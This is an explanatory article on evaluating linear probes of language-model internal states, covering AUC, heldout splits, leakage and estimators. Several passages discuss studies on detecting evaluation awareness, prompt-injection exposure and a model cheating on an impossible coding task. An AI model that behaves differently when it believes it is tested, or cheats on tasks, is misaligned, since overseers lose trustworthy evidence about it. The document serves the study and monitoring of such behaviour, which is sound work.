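# Evaluating internal state directions in language models with heldout AUC and layer sweeps

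## Linear probes, state directions and what the AUC measures

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. In work on language models, researchers usually use probes to test whether activations lie further along a particular direction when the model is in a certain internal state, such as being about to give a wrong answer or treating the prompt as a test. They fit the direction on labelled examples, score other examples with it, and measure how well the scores separate examples where the model is in that state from those where it isn't. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and researchers often compute it for each layer.

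### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a small feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what was already there, so that for one token position

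$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \text{output of layer } l .$$

This running vector is called the residual stream. McCormick (2025) compares it to an assembly line running straight from input to output, where each component reads from the stream and adds something back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

An activation here is the value of the residual stream at one token position after one layer. Many papers call it the hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta often used in probing studies, has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. Many studies use only the activations at the last token of the prompt, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

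Layers communicate through this sum, which is one reason to look for directions in it. *Talking Heads* found that two language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream, and that later layers read the features from those subspaces. One such subspace in GPT-2 had three dimensions. Looking for a state direction rests on the stronger conjecture that a single dimension is enough to represent the state.

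### The probe score

A linear probe consists of a vector $w$ with as many entries as the activation. Its score is the dot product

$$s(h) = w \cdot h = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d .$$

With three dimensions instead of 4,096, if $w = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$ and $h = (2,\ 5,\ 1)$, the score is $1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.0$. The 5 adds nothing because any part of $h$ at right angles to $w$ has no effect on the score. When $w$ has length one, as it does here, the score is how far the activation extends along the direction. Some researchers first subtract a reference point from $h$ or divide by the length of $w$, but neither step changes which of two examples scores higher. The simplest choice of $w$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

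### From image classifiers to a truth direction

Layer-by-layer probing began with images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the features at each layer of an image network to predict the picture's class, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block. The information about the class had become easier for a linear classifier to use, but its amount could not have increased, because each layer computes its features from the previous ones. Likewise, a low probe score at some layer of a language model means that a linear readout fails there, not necessarily that the information is missing.

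Language-model researchers later used probes to look for a direction separating true statements from false ones. Early truth probes generalised badly, for instance to statements containing the word "not". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes to LLaMA-2 models using short, unambiguous statements about cities, number sizes and Spanish vocabulary. In the two larger models, probes fitted on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The paper reports accuracy, not AUC. As a control, Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on some of the true/false sets, which is good evidence that the truth direction captured more than plausibility.

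It was unclear for some time why a model would develop such a direction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced one in a one-layer toy transformer in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. In its training data, true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements. The network first memorises individual facts. Much later, it learns to separate true statements from false ones, because identifying whether the text is true or false helps it predict the next tokens.

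### A state of the model or a property of the text

The truth of a statement such as "Chicago is in Canada" does not depend on who reads it, so the labels in *The Geometry of Truth* describe the text. They can stand in for the model's own judgement only because Marks and Tegmark used statements whose truth the models were very likely to know. For most internal states, text labels can't stand in for the state in this way, and a probe can score well by detecting a feature of the text that happens to accompany the state.

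The cleanest case is being about to answer wrongly, since the model's own behaviour supplies the label. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activation at the last token of a question, let the model answer, and graded the answer. The same question, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", may be labelled correct for one model and wrong for another, although some questions are hard for every model. A rival classifier that used only a numerical summary of the question's wording, produced by a separate OpenAI model, slightly beat the probe on trivia questions of the kind used for fitting. On a different kind of question, about the birth years of notable people, the probe's AUC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than that of the best rival method. This suggests that the probe detects something about the model beyond the difficulty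 of the question, though a text classifier's poor transfer is only indirect evidence for that.

Whether a model treats a prompt as a test is much harder to label. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concluded from its probes that models internally represent the difference between evaluation and deployment (ordinary use). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasted benchmark items with real user messages in six open models and reached peak AUCs above 0.7 in all of them. Yet a judge model found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of the texts the six models wrote. The models may recognise tests without saying so, or the probe may have learned what a benchmark item looks like.

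Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the second possibility on Llama 3.1 8B. She fitted a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from user requests, then had another model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation. It almost never did so for requests rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout. When she fitted the probe on data in which layout and purpose varied independently, the 94.5% fell to 7.2%. However, the test items came from the same four sources as the training items, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise the sources.

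The problem also affects published scores. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined 400 items on which several groups had scored their probes. The "testing" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" items are real user requests. He constructed a direction to carry no information about evaluation, and it still reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores. The wording of the prompts used for fitting also mattered. Two directions fitted with different ways of announcing a test, or ordinary use, were about 68 degrees apart on average.

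The source of a prompt can be a poor guide to the model's state. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it takes itself to be under evaluation. With a system prompt that reminded the model of its trained identity, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, and in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A study that labels prompts by source would put both in the positive class. On real user messages the rate was 14.8%, higher than on HarmBench. The sign is also an imperfect measure of the state, because it is a trained behaviour that relies on conspicuous exam-like cues. When Donnelly and colleagues used the sign as the label, none of their ten linear probes recovered it reliably.

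Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, induced moods with system prompts. They had models answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposed prompts, one asking for a sad manner and the other for a happy one, and based the direction on the difference between the average activations. They did the same for boredom and interest, and for two other pairs. They then scored 40 new texts written to express one mood or the other. Depending on the model and the mood, the two class averages were 1.54 to 6.29 within-class standard deviations apart at the best layer, a large separation. But a direction that tracked only cheerful wording would also pass this test. There may be no sharp line between being in a mood and representing text in that mood for a system whose every state arises from processing text. A researcher who claims that a model is in a mood should at least say what would distinguish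 this from representing text in that mood.

### Computing an AUC by hand

Suppose a fitted direction gives these scores to eight new examples, four with the state (positives) and four without it (negatives):

- positives: 2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3
- negatives: 1.1, 0.6, 0.3, −0.5

Turning scores into verdicts requires a threshold. Each threshold gives a true positive rate, the share of positives that score at or above it, and a false positive rate, the share of negatives that do.

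| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| above 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The area under it divides into four strips of width 0.25, with average heights of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1, so the area is 0.25 × 3.125 ≈ 0.78. The curve slopes in the third strip because a positive and a negative tie at 0.3.

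A second route gives the same number without any curve. Pair every positive with every negative, and count one for each pair in which the positive scores higher and one half for each tie:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \in +} \sum_{j \in -} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j] \right).$$

The positives at 2.1 and 1.4 score above all four negatives, and the one at 0.9 scores above three. The one at 0.3 scores above the negative at −0.5, ties with the negative at 0.3 and scores below the other two, so it adds 1.5. The total is 12.5 out of 16 pairs, or 0.78. Counting pairs gives the same result as measuring the area under the curve because each strip under the curve belongs to one negative, and the strip's height is the share of positives that score above that negative. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly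 chosen negative, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that positives tend to score below negatives.

### What the AUC is good for and what it hides

Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, depends on the threshold. On the eight scores above, a threshold of 0 gets five examples right and a threshold of 0.8 gets six, although the direction is the same. The threshold is an unnecessary complication when testing whether a direction exists. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues say they used the AUC for this reason. It stays the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the scores, so they did not have to convert scores into probabilities or pick a cut-off.

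Accuracy also depends on how common each class is. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe that gives every question the same score and always predicts success is 90% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 because every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer is tied. Adding more negatives from the same distribution doesn't change the expected AUC, though the number of examples in each class affects how precise the estimate is.

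The price of ignoring thresholds is that the AUC has little to say about using the probe. It carries no information about calibration, that is, whether examples with a stated probability of 0.8 turn out positive 80% of the time. Multiplying every score by ten changes nothing in the AUC and would ruin any such probability. The AUC also averages over all false positive rates, including those at which no one would run a monitor. Consider two invented probes, both with an AUC of 0.9:

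- Probe A ranks 80% of the positives above every negative and scatters the remaining 20% at random among the negatives.
- Probe B ranks 80% of the negatives below every positive and scatters the remaining 20% at random among the positives.

If probes A and B are run on 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are positive, with thresholds that flag 1% of the negatives, each raises 99 false alarms. Probe A catches 80 of the 100 positives, and probe B catches about 5. The two probes give comparable evidence that a direction exists, but anyone building a monitor also needs the left end of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is low.

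### Why the training AUC says nothing

All of this assumes that the scores come from examples that were not used to fit the direction. The AUC on the fitting examples is nearly uninformative, for a reason that basic linear algebra explains.

Take 200 activations of 4,096 numbers each, and suppose they are in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Give each one a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A direction that reproduces the labels exactly has to satisfy 200 equations,

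$$w \cdot h_i = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 200,$$

in 4,096 unknowns. Because the activations are linearly independent, the equations always have a solution, and in fact a whole family of solutions with 3,896 dimensions to spare. Every positive then scores +1 and every negative −1, and the training AUC is exactly 1. The labels came from a coin, so there was nothing to find. Collecting more data helps more slowly than one might hope: by a classical counting result, random labels on points in general position remain separable with probability one half even at 8,192 examples, twice the number of dimensions.

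The difference of means has the same problem, even though it never searches for a separating direction. Each example is included in the average of its own class and pulls the direction slightly towards itself, and these effects add up over thousands of dimensions. If the activations were pure noise of equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, with 100 examples in each class, the two classes' training scores would lie about nine standard deviations apart, which again means a training AUC of practically 1. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the effect is usually weaker, but the training AUC doesn't show how much of it remains.

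Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many features can overfit, which would make its measurements meaningless, and they recommended reducing the number of features. Current work on language models mostly keeps the full activation and relies on heldout data, meaning labelled examples that were not used to fit the direction or to choose the layer or any other setting. On these examples, the AUC of a direction fitted to random labels scatters around 0.5, while a direction that reflects something real can do well even if it was fitted on very few examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 160 questions were enough for a robust correctness direction, and that 2,560 matched the performance they obtained with all 48,540. With 160 examples and thousands of dimensions, a direction could have reached a perfect training AUC for any labels.

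## Labelling the state and keeping heldout data separate

A heldout AUC measures how well a direction predicts the labels of new examples. What researchers can conclude from it about the model's internal state depends on where the labels came from, which activation they took from each text, and how much the heldout examples differ from those used for fitting. Researchers make these choices before fitting the direction, and no fitting method can correct a bad choice.

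### Inducing the state

One way to obtain labels is to induce the state, as Martorell and Bianchi did with opposed system prompts. The sad prompt asked for a melancholic tone and heavy, reflective wording, and banned exclamation marks. The model answered the same neutral questions under both prompts, with each answer limited to 64 tokens. At every layer, Martorell and Bianchi averaged the residual stream over each answer's tokens, then took the difference between the two class means. They divided each coordinate of that difference by the coordinate's within-class variance, because in some models a single coordinate varies so much that it would otherwise dominate the direction. They then chose the layer that best separated their 40 test texts.

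Because the questions are the same under both prompts, a probe can't separate the classes by topic. It could still use the instruction, which every token of the answer can attend to, or the wording that the instruction produces. Martorell and Bianchi removed the instruction in a later test. They had the models rewrite replies in existing conversations under requests such as "Please respond in the happiest way possible", then deleted the request and scored the new reply with the rest of the conversation in place. The replies still scored in the expected order in all 32 combinations of model and mood, significantly so in 31. The direction therefore doesn't depend on having the instruction in the context. But the cheerful or gloomy wording remained, and they concede that their probes may measure "something closer to expressed affect".

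This is hard to avoid with induced states. A researcher could run the model over one fixed, neutral answer under both system prompts. That would remove the difference in wording, but the instruction would again differ between the two conditions.

### Reading the label from the outcome

Researchers can also label a state by whether the model succeeded or failed at its task. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence instead of adding one token at a time. They had each model attempt the same programming problems several times, and labelled an attempt positive if the program passed its unit tests and negative if it failed.

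Assigning these labels requires no judgment about what the state looks like, but the labels are confounded with problem difficulty. Most attempts at an easy problem pass and most attempts at a hard one fail, so a direction that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones will predict the outcome quite well. Suppose four of five attempts at an easy problem pass, and one of five at a hard problem. A probe that scores every attempt at the easy problem 1 and every attempt at the hard problem 0 cannot distinguish between attempts at the same problem. Of the 25 pairs of a passing and a failing attempt, it still ranks 16 correctly, ties 8 and gets 1 wrong. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 20/25 = 0.80.

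Miglani and colleagues therefore compared attempts only with other attempts at the same problem. They computed an AUC for each of the $P$ problems that had at least one pass and one failure, and averaged them with equal weight:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} \text{AUC}_p .$$

Difficulty is the same for every attempt at a problem, so it adds the same amount to both scores in a pair and doesn't change their order. The probe in the example ties every pair within a problem and gets a within-problem AUC of 0.5.

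In follow-up experiments, they also removed problem difficulty from the fitting by subtracting each problem's average activation from all attempts at it before taking the difference of means. Doing the same subtraction on heldout data doesn't change the within-problem AUC, because it shifts all scores for a problem by the same amount.

Computing AUC within each problem excludes problems that the model always solves or always fails, and these can be the majority. One sample began with 120 problems and five attempts at each, but 19 problems (95 attempts) remained. The result then applies only to problems of middling difficulty for that model. When a problem has one pass and four failures, its AUC is based on just four comparisons.

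Besides difficulty, style may also correlate with success, since passing programs may be shorter or more conventional. To test this, Miglani and colleagues made small edits to working code, such as replacing < with <=, and compared edited programs that passed with edited programs that failed. The AUC for DiffuCoder-7B was 0.670 on 392 edited programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another. Both are well below the model's 0.842 on its own attempts, although that figure comes from a different sample. Some of the signal therefore remains when style hardly differs. But the edits caused these failures, not the model, so the label describes the text the model is reading. Even for the model's own attempts, the activation is averaged over a finished program. A claim that a model is *about to* fail needs an activation from before the answer, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues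 recorded at the end of the question.

The model also tends to be more confident on attempts that succeed. On the 19 problems, ranking attempts by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were gave an AUC of 0.838, almost the same as the probe's.

### Assigning the label from context

Researchers can also label an example by the situation they put the model in. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent opens while working, such as an email. Each point where the agent is about to respond is labelled positive if the latest tool result contains an attack, whether or not the agent then obeys it. This separates exposure to an attack from compliance with it, which an outcome label would not do. However, because the label is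 based on the input, an example still counts as positive when the model fails to register the attack, and a probe can score well by recognising phrases common in attacks.

Matched prompts reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 pairs of prompts for each of six supposed states. The prompts in each pair contain the same question and differ only in a prefix. For awareness of being evaluated, one prefix states that the answer will be scored and the other that a friend is asking casually. A probe could still separate the prompts by the wording of their prefixes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, probes on the first layer's output separated "answer immediately" from "take your time" prompts with an accuracy of 1.00, and safety-critical from no-stakes prompts with 0.95. A single attention step can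 carry traces of particular words to the last position, but it seems unlikely to be enough for judging what is at stake. These probes were therefore probably detecting the wording, at least in the early layers.

A better defence is to vary the suspected confound independently of the label. Devbunova crossed purpose with layout using four sets of prompts: ordinary benchmark questions, ordinary user requests, user requests rewritten in a benchmark format, and conversational test items (opening turns from a dialogue dataset). Layout then no longer predicts the label. Each further confound would need the same treatment, which would double the number of prompt sets.

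A direction can separate activations almost perfectly by context label and still predict the outcome label no better than chance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems in which an earlier answer was either correct or silently replaced by a wrong one. Probes fitted to detect the wrong answer had AUCs above 0.98 in all five model variants. On problems that the model could otherwise solve, the same scores predicted whether the error would spoil the final answer with AUCs of only 0.47 to 0.53. The AUCs above 0.98 are therefore not evidence that models know when they are about to fail, though a direction fitted to the outcome label might still predict failure.

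### Token position and pooling

A linear probe needs one vector per text. Researchers either take the activation at a single position, most often the last token of the prompt, or average the activations over many tokens (mean pooling).

The last prompt token suits states that are supposed to precede the answer, because the model hasn't written any of the answer yet. Dong and colleagues read the activation just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In the two models where they compared positions, the signal was strongest around that marker. It could persist through the model's reasoning, but it weakened once the model had written its tool call. At that point, probes that fitted the training data well did worse on new kinds of attack.

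Averaging over the response suits a state that is supposed to last while the model writes, such as a mood, but it also mixes in whatever the model wrote. Averaging over the prompt has a similar drawback, which is easiest to see before the first layer, where each activation is just the vector for its own token. In the arithmetic problems of Goel and colleagues, the correct and corrupted prompts end in the same token, so the last-token AUC there was exactly 0.500. An average over the whole prompt includes the vectors for the wrong digits, so a probe could separate the classes before the model had computed anything. At the best layers, the last-token and prompt-average AUCs were within 0.005 of each other in every model.

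The score at a single token position is sensitive to the text immediately before it. Martorell and Bianchi compared mood scores at the first token of a model's reply to an ordinary message and the first token of its reply to a question about its mood. The median difference was 3.1 standard deviations. An unrelated question about the length of the previous response moved the score just as far. If the positive prompts in a dataset end with a different kind of request from the negative ones, a shift of this size could produce a high AUC on its own.

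A probe should be tested at the same kind of position where it was fitted, unless the study is testing transfer between positions. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) fitted probes at the last token of a prompt and applied them at the end of claims that the model had written. It lists the change of position as a limitation because it did not analyse the effect. When such a probe fails, the state may be absent, or the direction may not carry over to the other position.

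### Random rows and whole groups

Once each example has a label and an activation, the researcher must choose which examples to hold out. A good AUC supports a broader claim when the heldout examples share less with the examples used to fit the direction.

| Heldout examples | What a good AUC supports |
|---|---|
| Random rows | The direction predicts the label for more examples from the same mixture, if no near-copies cross the split |
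| Whole groups, such as all attempts at one problem | It also works for new problems, people or documents of the same kind |
| New conditions, such as an attack absent from the fitting data | It doesn't depend on features peculiar to the conditions used for fitting |
| New datasets | It doesn't depend on the construction of one dataset, unless the other has the same confound |

Holding out random rows is the minimum. It reveals directions that merely fit noise, the failure that makes training AUC useless, but only if the heldout rows are really separate from the fitting data. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) ran a control with two models fine-tuned on random splits of data unrelated to honesty. The control should have shown no separation, but the heldout AUC was close to 1.0. The dataset contained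 identical and nearly identical activations, and random folds had put some copies in the fitting data and others in the heldout data, so a probe could classify heldout copies correctly by memorising the copies it was fitted on. Keeping all copies in the same fold removed the leak.

Information can leak between training and heldout data even when no example is copied. In a set of questions about scientists, several concern the same person, and a model that knows little about that person will tend to get all of them wrong. A probe that recognises the person can then predict errors on heldout questions without detecting anything about errors in general. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared random splits with splits that keep each scientist's questions together. For a small neural-network probe, the random split raised the AUC from 0.765 to 0.904 on a Llama model, from 0.681 to 0.867 on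 a Mistral model and from 0.713 to 0.863 on a Qwen model. Part of the rise may come from how the AUC was calculated, since the grouped figures pool scores from several folds and the random ones come from a single split. Another detection method in the same comparison gained at most 0.026, so the effect of a leak depends on the method as well as the data.

Grouping sometimes makes little difference. When Goel and colleagues repeated their evaluation with all versions of a problem in the same fold, the AUC moved by at most 0.003. But a researcher can't know in advance whether grouping will matter, and splitting by group requires only a list of which examples belong together.

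### When leakage lowers the score

Leakage usually makes a probe look better than it is, but with paired data it can make the probe look worse, as happened to Yen. He used NQ-Swap, a dataset of questions with accompanying passages. Each example has one version where the passage agrees with the known answer and another where that answer is replaced with a different name or date, so the passage conflicts with what the model has learned. Yen fitted probes to distinguish conflict from no conflict, using 852 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

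Splitting the rows at random gave a heldout accuracy of 0.244 at layer 8, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping the two versions of each example on the same side of the split gave 0.56 at layer 8 and about 0.88 at the best layer.

The low figure has a simple explanation. Write the two activations of a pair as $c + d$, with label +1, and $c - d$, with label −1. The vector $c$ is what the two versions share, such as the question and most of the passage, and $d$ is half the difference between them. Suppose only the first version is in the fitting data and the probe fits it exactly:

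$$w \cdot c + w \cdot d = 1 .$$

The score of the heldout version is then

$$w \cdot c - w \cdot d = 1 - 2\,(w \cdot d),$$

which has the correct, negative sign only if $w \cdot d$ is greater than one half. In other words, more than half of the fitted score has to come from the difference between the versions. In an early layer the two versions are nearly identical, and a probe with thousands of dimensions can fit the label using the particular question. The heldout version contains the same question and has the opposite label, so the probe gets it wrong.

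If both versions are in the fitting data, the probe also has to satisfy $w \cdot c - w \cdot d = -1$. Together the two equations give $w \cdot c = 0$ and $w \cdot d = 1$, so the probe has to use the difference between the versions instead of the question. Real probes don't fit every label exactly, but including both versions still pushes them toward using the difference.

A leak therefore raises the score when near-copies have the same label, as Zolfaghari's duplicates do, because memorising one gives the right answer for the other. When their labels are opposite, memorising one gives the wrong answer for the other and lowers the score. The arithmetic probes of Goel and colleagues were unaffected, although their correct and corrupted prompts also form pairs with opposite labels. The inequality suggests that this is because the difference between the versions was so easy to detect that it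 outweighed everything they shared.

Reversing the direction to turn an accuracy of 0.244 into 0.756 would be a mistake, because the reversed score measures only how well the probe memorised the other half of each pair. The leak can also distort the choice of layer, since its effect is larger where the signal is weaker. Yen concluded that heldout accuracy from a leaky split is no basis for choosing a layer. Even after he corrected the split, many of his probes' high AUCs on other data were no better than those of random directions.

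Designs with matched prompts need the same care. Li and colleagues describe an 80/20 stratified split, which balances the labels but doesn't by itself keep pairs together. Separating pairs would have lowered their scores, so it can't explain the near-perfect accuracies. Repeated wording in the prefixes could explain them. To prevent that leak, the researcher has to hold out whole phrasings, because keeping pairs together isn't enough.

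### New conditions and new datasets

Leaving out a condition tests whether a direction depends on details of the conditions used for fitting. Goel and colleagues used arithmetic problems with five types of error, including answers too large by one, answers ten times too large and answers in the wrong unit. They fitted the probe on four types and tested it on the fifth. The AUC stayed above 0.91 for every type in every model, including the off-by-one errors, which look most like correct answers. A probe that detected implausibly large numbers could not have done this. Goel and colleagues pooled the correct contexts across the splits, so only the errors were new in each test.

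Dong and colleagues combined four sets of agent instructions, four groups of tasks and six attacks into 92 usable settings, and fitted their probes on eight of them. In 16 of the others, the instructions, tasks and attack were all new to the probe. On these 16, the AUC was between 0.934 and 0.979 at the best layer of each of eight models. With very little fitting data, the training AUC rose quickly while the AUC on the new settings lagged behind, which suggests that the probe was relying on details of the training settings. The gap narrowed with more examples. The AUC on the new settings is much better evidence of a general signal than a random split of the eight settings would have been. It doesn't show that the signal comes from the model recognising an attack, since any instruction planted in a tool result might produce it.

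A test of this kind only works if the activations vary within the condition left out. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 report that LessWrong's automated filter rejected, shows what happens when they don't vary. Its author gave Gemma-2-2B an impossible coding task in 17 combinations of scenario and steering (adding a vector to the activations). Each combination produced about 50 responses, and another model judged which of them cheated. Probes at the last prompt token predicted cheating with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 in random folds, but only 0.49 to 0.52 on combinations left out of the fitting data. The author concluded that the probes had only identified the combination.

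The general worry is reasonable, but the reported numbers are not evidence for it. As the report describes the set-up, all responses in one combination follow the same prompt and the same steering, so they share a single activation at the last prompt token. Their scores are therefore tied, and the AUC within a left-out combination has to be 0.5 whatever the model represents. The high figures don't fit the set-up either, because even a probe that identified every combination perfectly and ranked them by the report's cheating rates would reach an AUC of only about 0.75. The probes may have been fitted to a different round of labels.

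A new dataset is usually, but not always, the most demanding test. Dong and colleagues found that a probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on two other collections of attacks, and that with moderate amounts of fitting data it did better there than on the 16 new settings of the original benchmark. A new dataset can also have the same confound as the old one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* fitted a direction on contrasting prompt pairs and tested it on 100 items from the MASK benchmark and 100 real user messages. A direction that reflects only layout could still pass this test, even though the examples were new.

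Researchers need to choose the layer without using the final heldout examples, whichever split they use. Otherwise, the best of several dozen AUCs will be too high, partly by luck. Martorell and Bianchi chose each layer on the same 40 texts from which they report the separation, which they call optimistic. Miglani and colleagues report the maximum over layers without a further holdout. Dong and colleagues selected the layer by its AUC on the 16 new settings. To avoid this problem, researchers can split off a third set of examples by the same groups or conditions, and use it to pick the layer and any other setting before scoring the heldout data once.

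## Fitting the direction

Most probing studies compute a direction from the labelled fitting data using the difference of means, Fisher's linear discriminant or regularised logistic regression. These methods can produce directions more than 60 degrees apart on the same data, and one can miss most of a signal that another detects almost perfectly.

### Three estimators

The difference of means subtracts the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives:

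$$\Delta\mu = \mu_+ - \mu_- .$$

It ignores how much activations vary within each class. If they vary a lot along this direction for reasons unrelated to the state, the scores of the two classes overlap.

Fisher's discriminant corrects for this variation. It uses the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together around the class means:

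$$w_F = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu .$$

No other direction gives a larger separation on the fitting data. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, and $\Sigma_W$ is known exactly, no other way of scoring the activations has a higher AUC.

Logistic regression searches for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

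where $y_i$ is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The sum grows when examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary or only just on the right side. The last term is a penalty on long weight vectors. Many papers report $C = 1/\alpha$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty.

Eight invented activations with two coordinates show the difference:

- positives: (4, 2), (3, −1), (1, 1), (0, −2)
- negatives: (−4, −2), (−3, 1), (−1, −1), (0, 2)

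The class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so $\Delta\mu = (4, 0)$. Within each class, both coordinates have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, which gives

$$w_F = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 \\ -1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Logistic regression has no such formula, but a numerical search with $\alpha = 1$ gives (1.08, −0.43).

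| Estimator | Direction, scaled to length one | Angle below the first axis | Training AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, α = 1 | (0.93, −0.37) | 22° | 1 |
| Fisher's discriminant | (0.86, −0.51) | 31° | 1 |

The logistic direction depends on the penalty strength $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, it lies within 2 degrees of the difference of means. The weights are then so small that every example has nearly the same predicted probability and contributes equally to the direction, and these contributions add up to the difference of means. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the angle settles at 18 degrees, and the direction is the one that maximizes the gap between the closest examples of the two classes. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant find the same direction given equal covariance in the two classes and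 unlimited data, a limit that probing studies rarely come near.

### Too few examples for the covariance

Fisher's formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma_W$, which doesn't exist when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The deviations of 200 examples from their two class means span at most 198 directions. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,898 directions, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero. With slightly more examples than dimensions, the inverse exists, but the smallest estimated variances are far too low, and dividing by them magnifies noise.

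The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used it to define a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Let $v_k$ be an eigenvector of $\Sigma_W$, that is, one of the perpendicular axes along which the within-class variation is uncorrelated, and let $e_k$ be the variance along it. The formula divides the part of $\Delta\mu$ along $v_k$ by $e_k + \lambda$. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every $e_k$, all parts shrink by about the same factor and $w_\lambda$ points along the difference of means. As $\lambda$ falls, the parts in low-variance directions gain weight, and if $\Sigma_W$ has an inverse, $w_\lambda$ approaches Fisher's discriminant.

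If $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, $w_\lambda$ approaches the part of $\Delta\mu$ that is orthogonal to every direction in which the fitting examples vary around their class means. In that limit, all fitting positives have one score and all fitting negatives have another, so the classes look infinitely well separated, even if the labels are random.

Sadeghi and Becker measure $\lambda$ in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension, because the same raw value has different effects in different models. This average was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. In the two-dimensional example, $\tau$ is 2.5, and the direction moves from 31 degrees at $\lambda = 0$ to 17 degrees at $\lambda = \tau$ and 3 degrees at $\lambda = 10\tau$.

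They tested 13 values of $\lambda$ and the difference of means in three models on two tasks, separating true from false answers and positive from negative reviews. In all six combinations of model and task, the heldout AUC was highest near $\lambda = \tau$, at 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached only 0.60 to 0.89. A researcher who had tried only the difference of means could have reported weak evidence for a distinction that another linear probe detects well. Taking the best of 14 heldout AUCs inflates the peak a little, but by far less than this gap.

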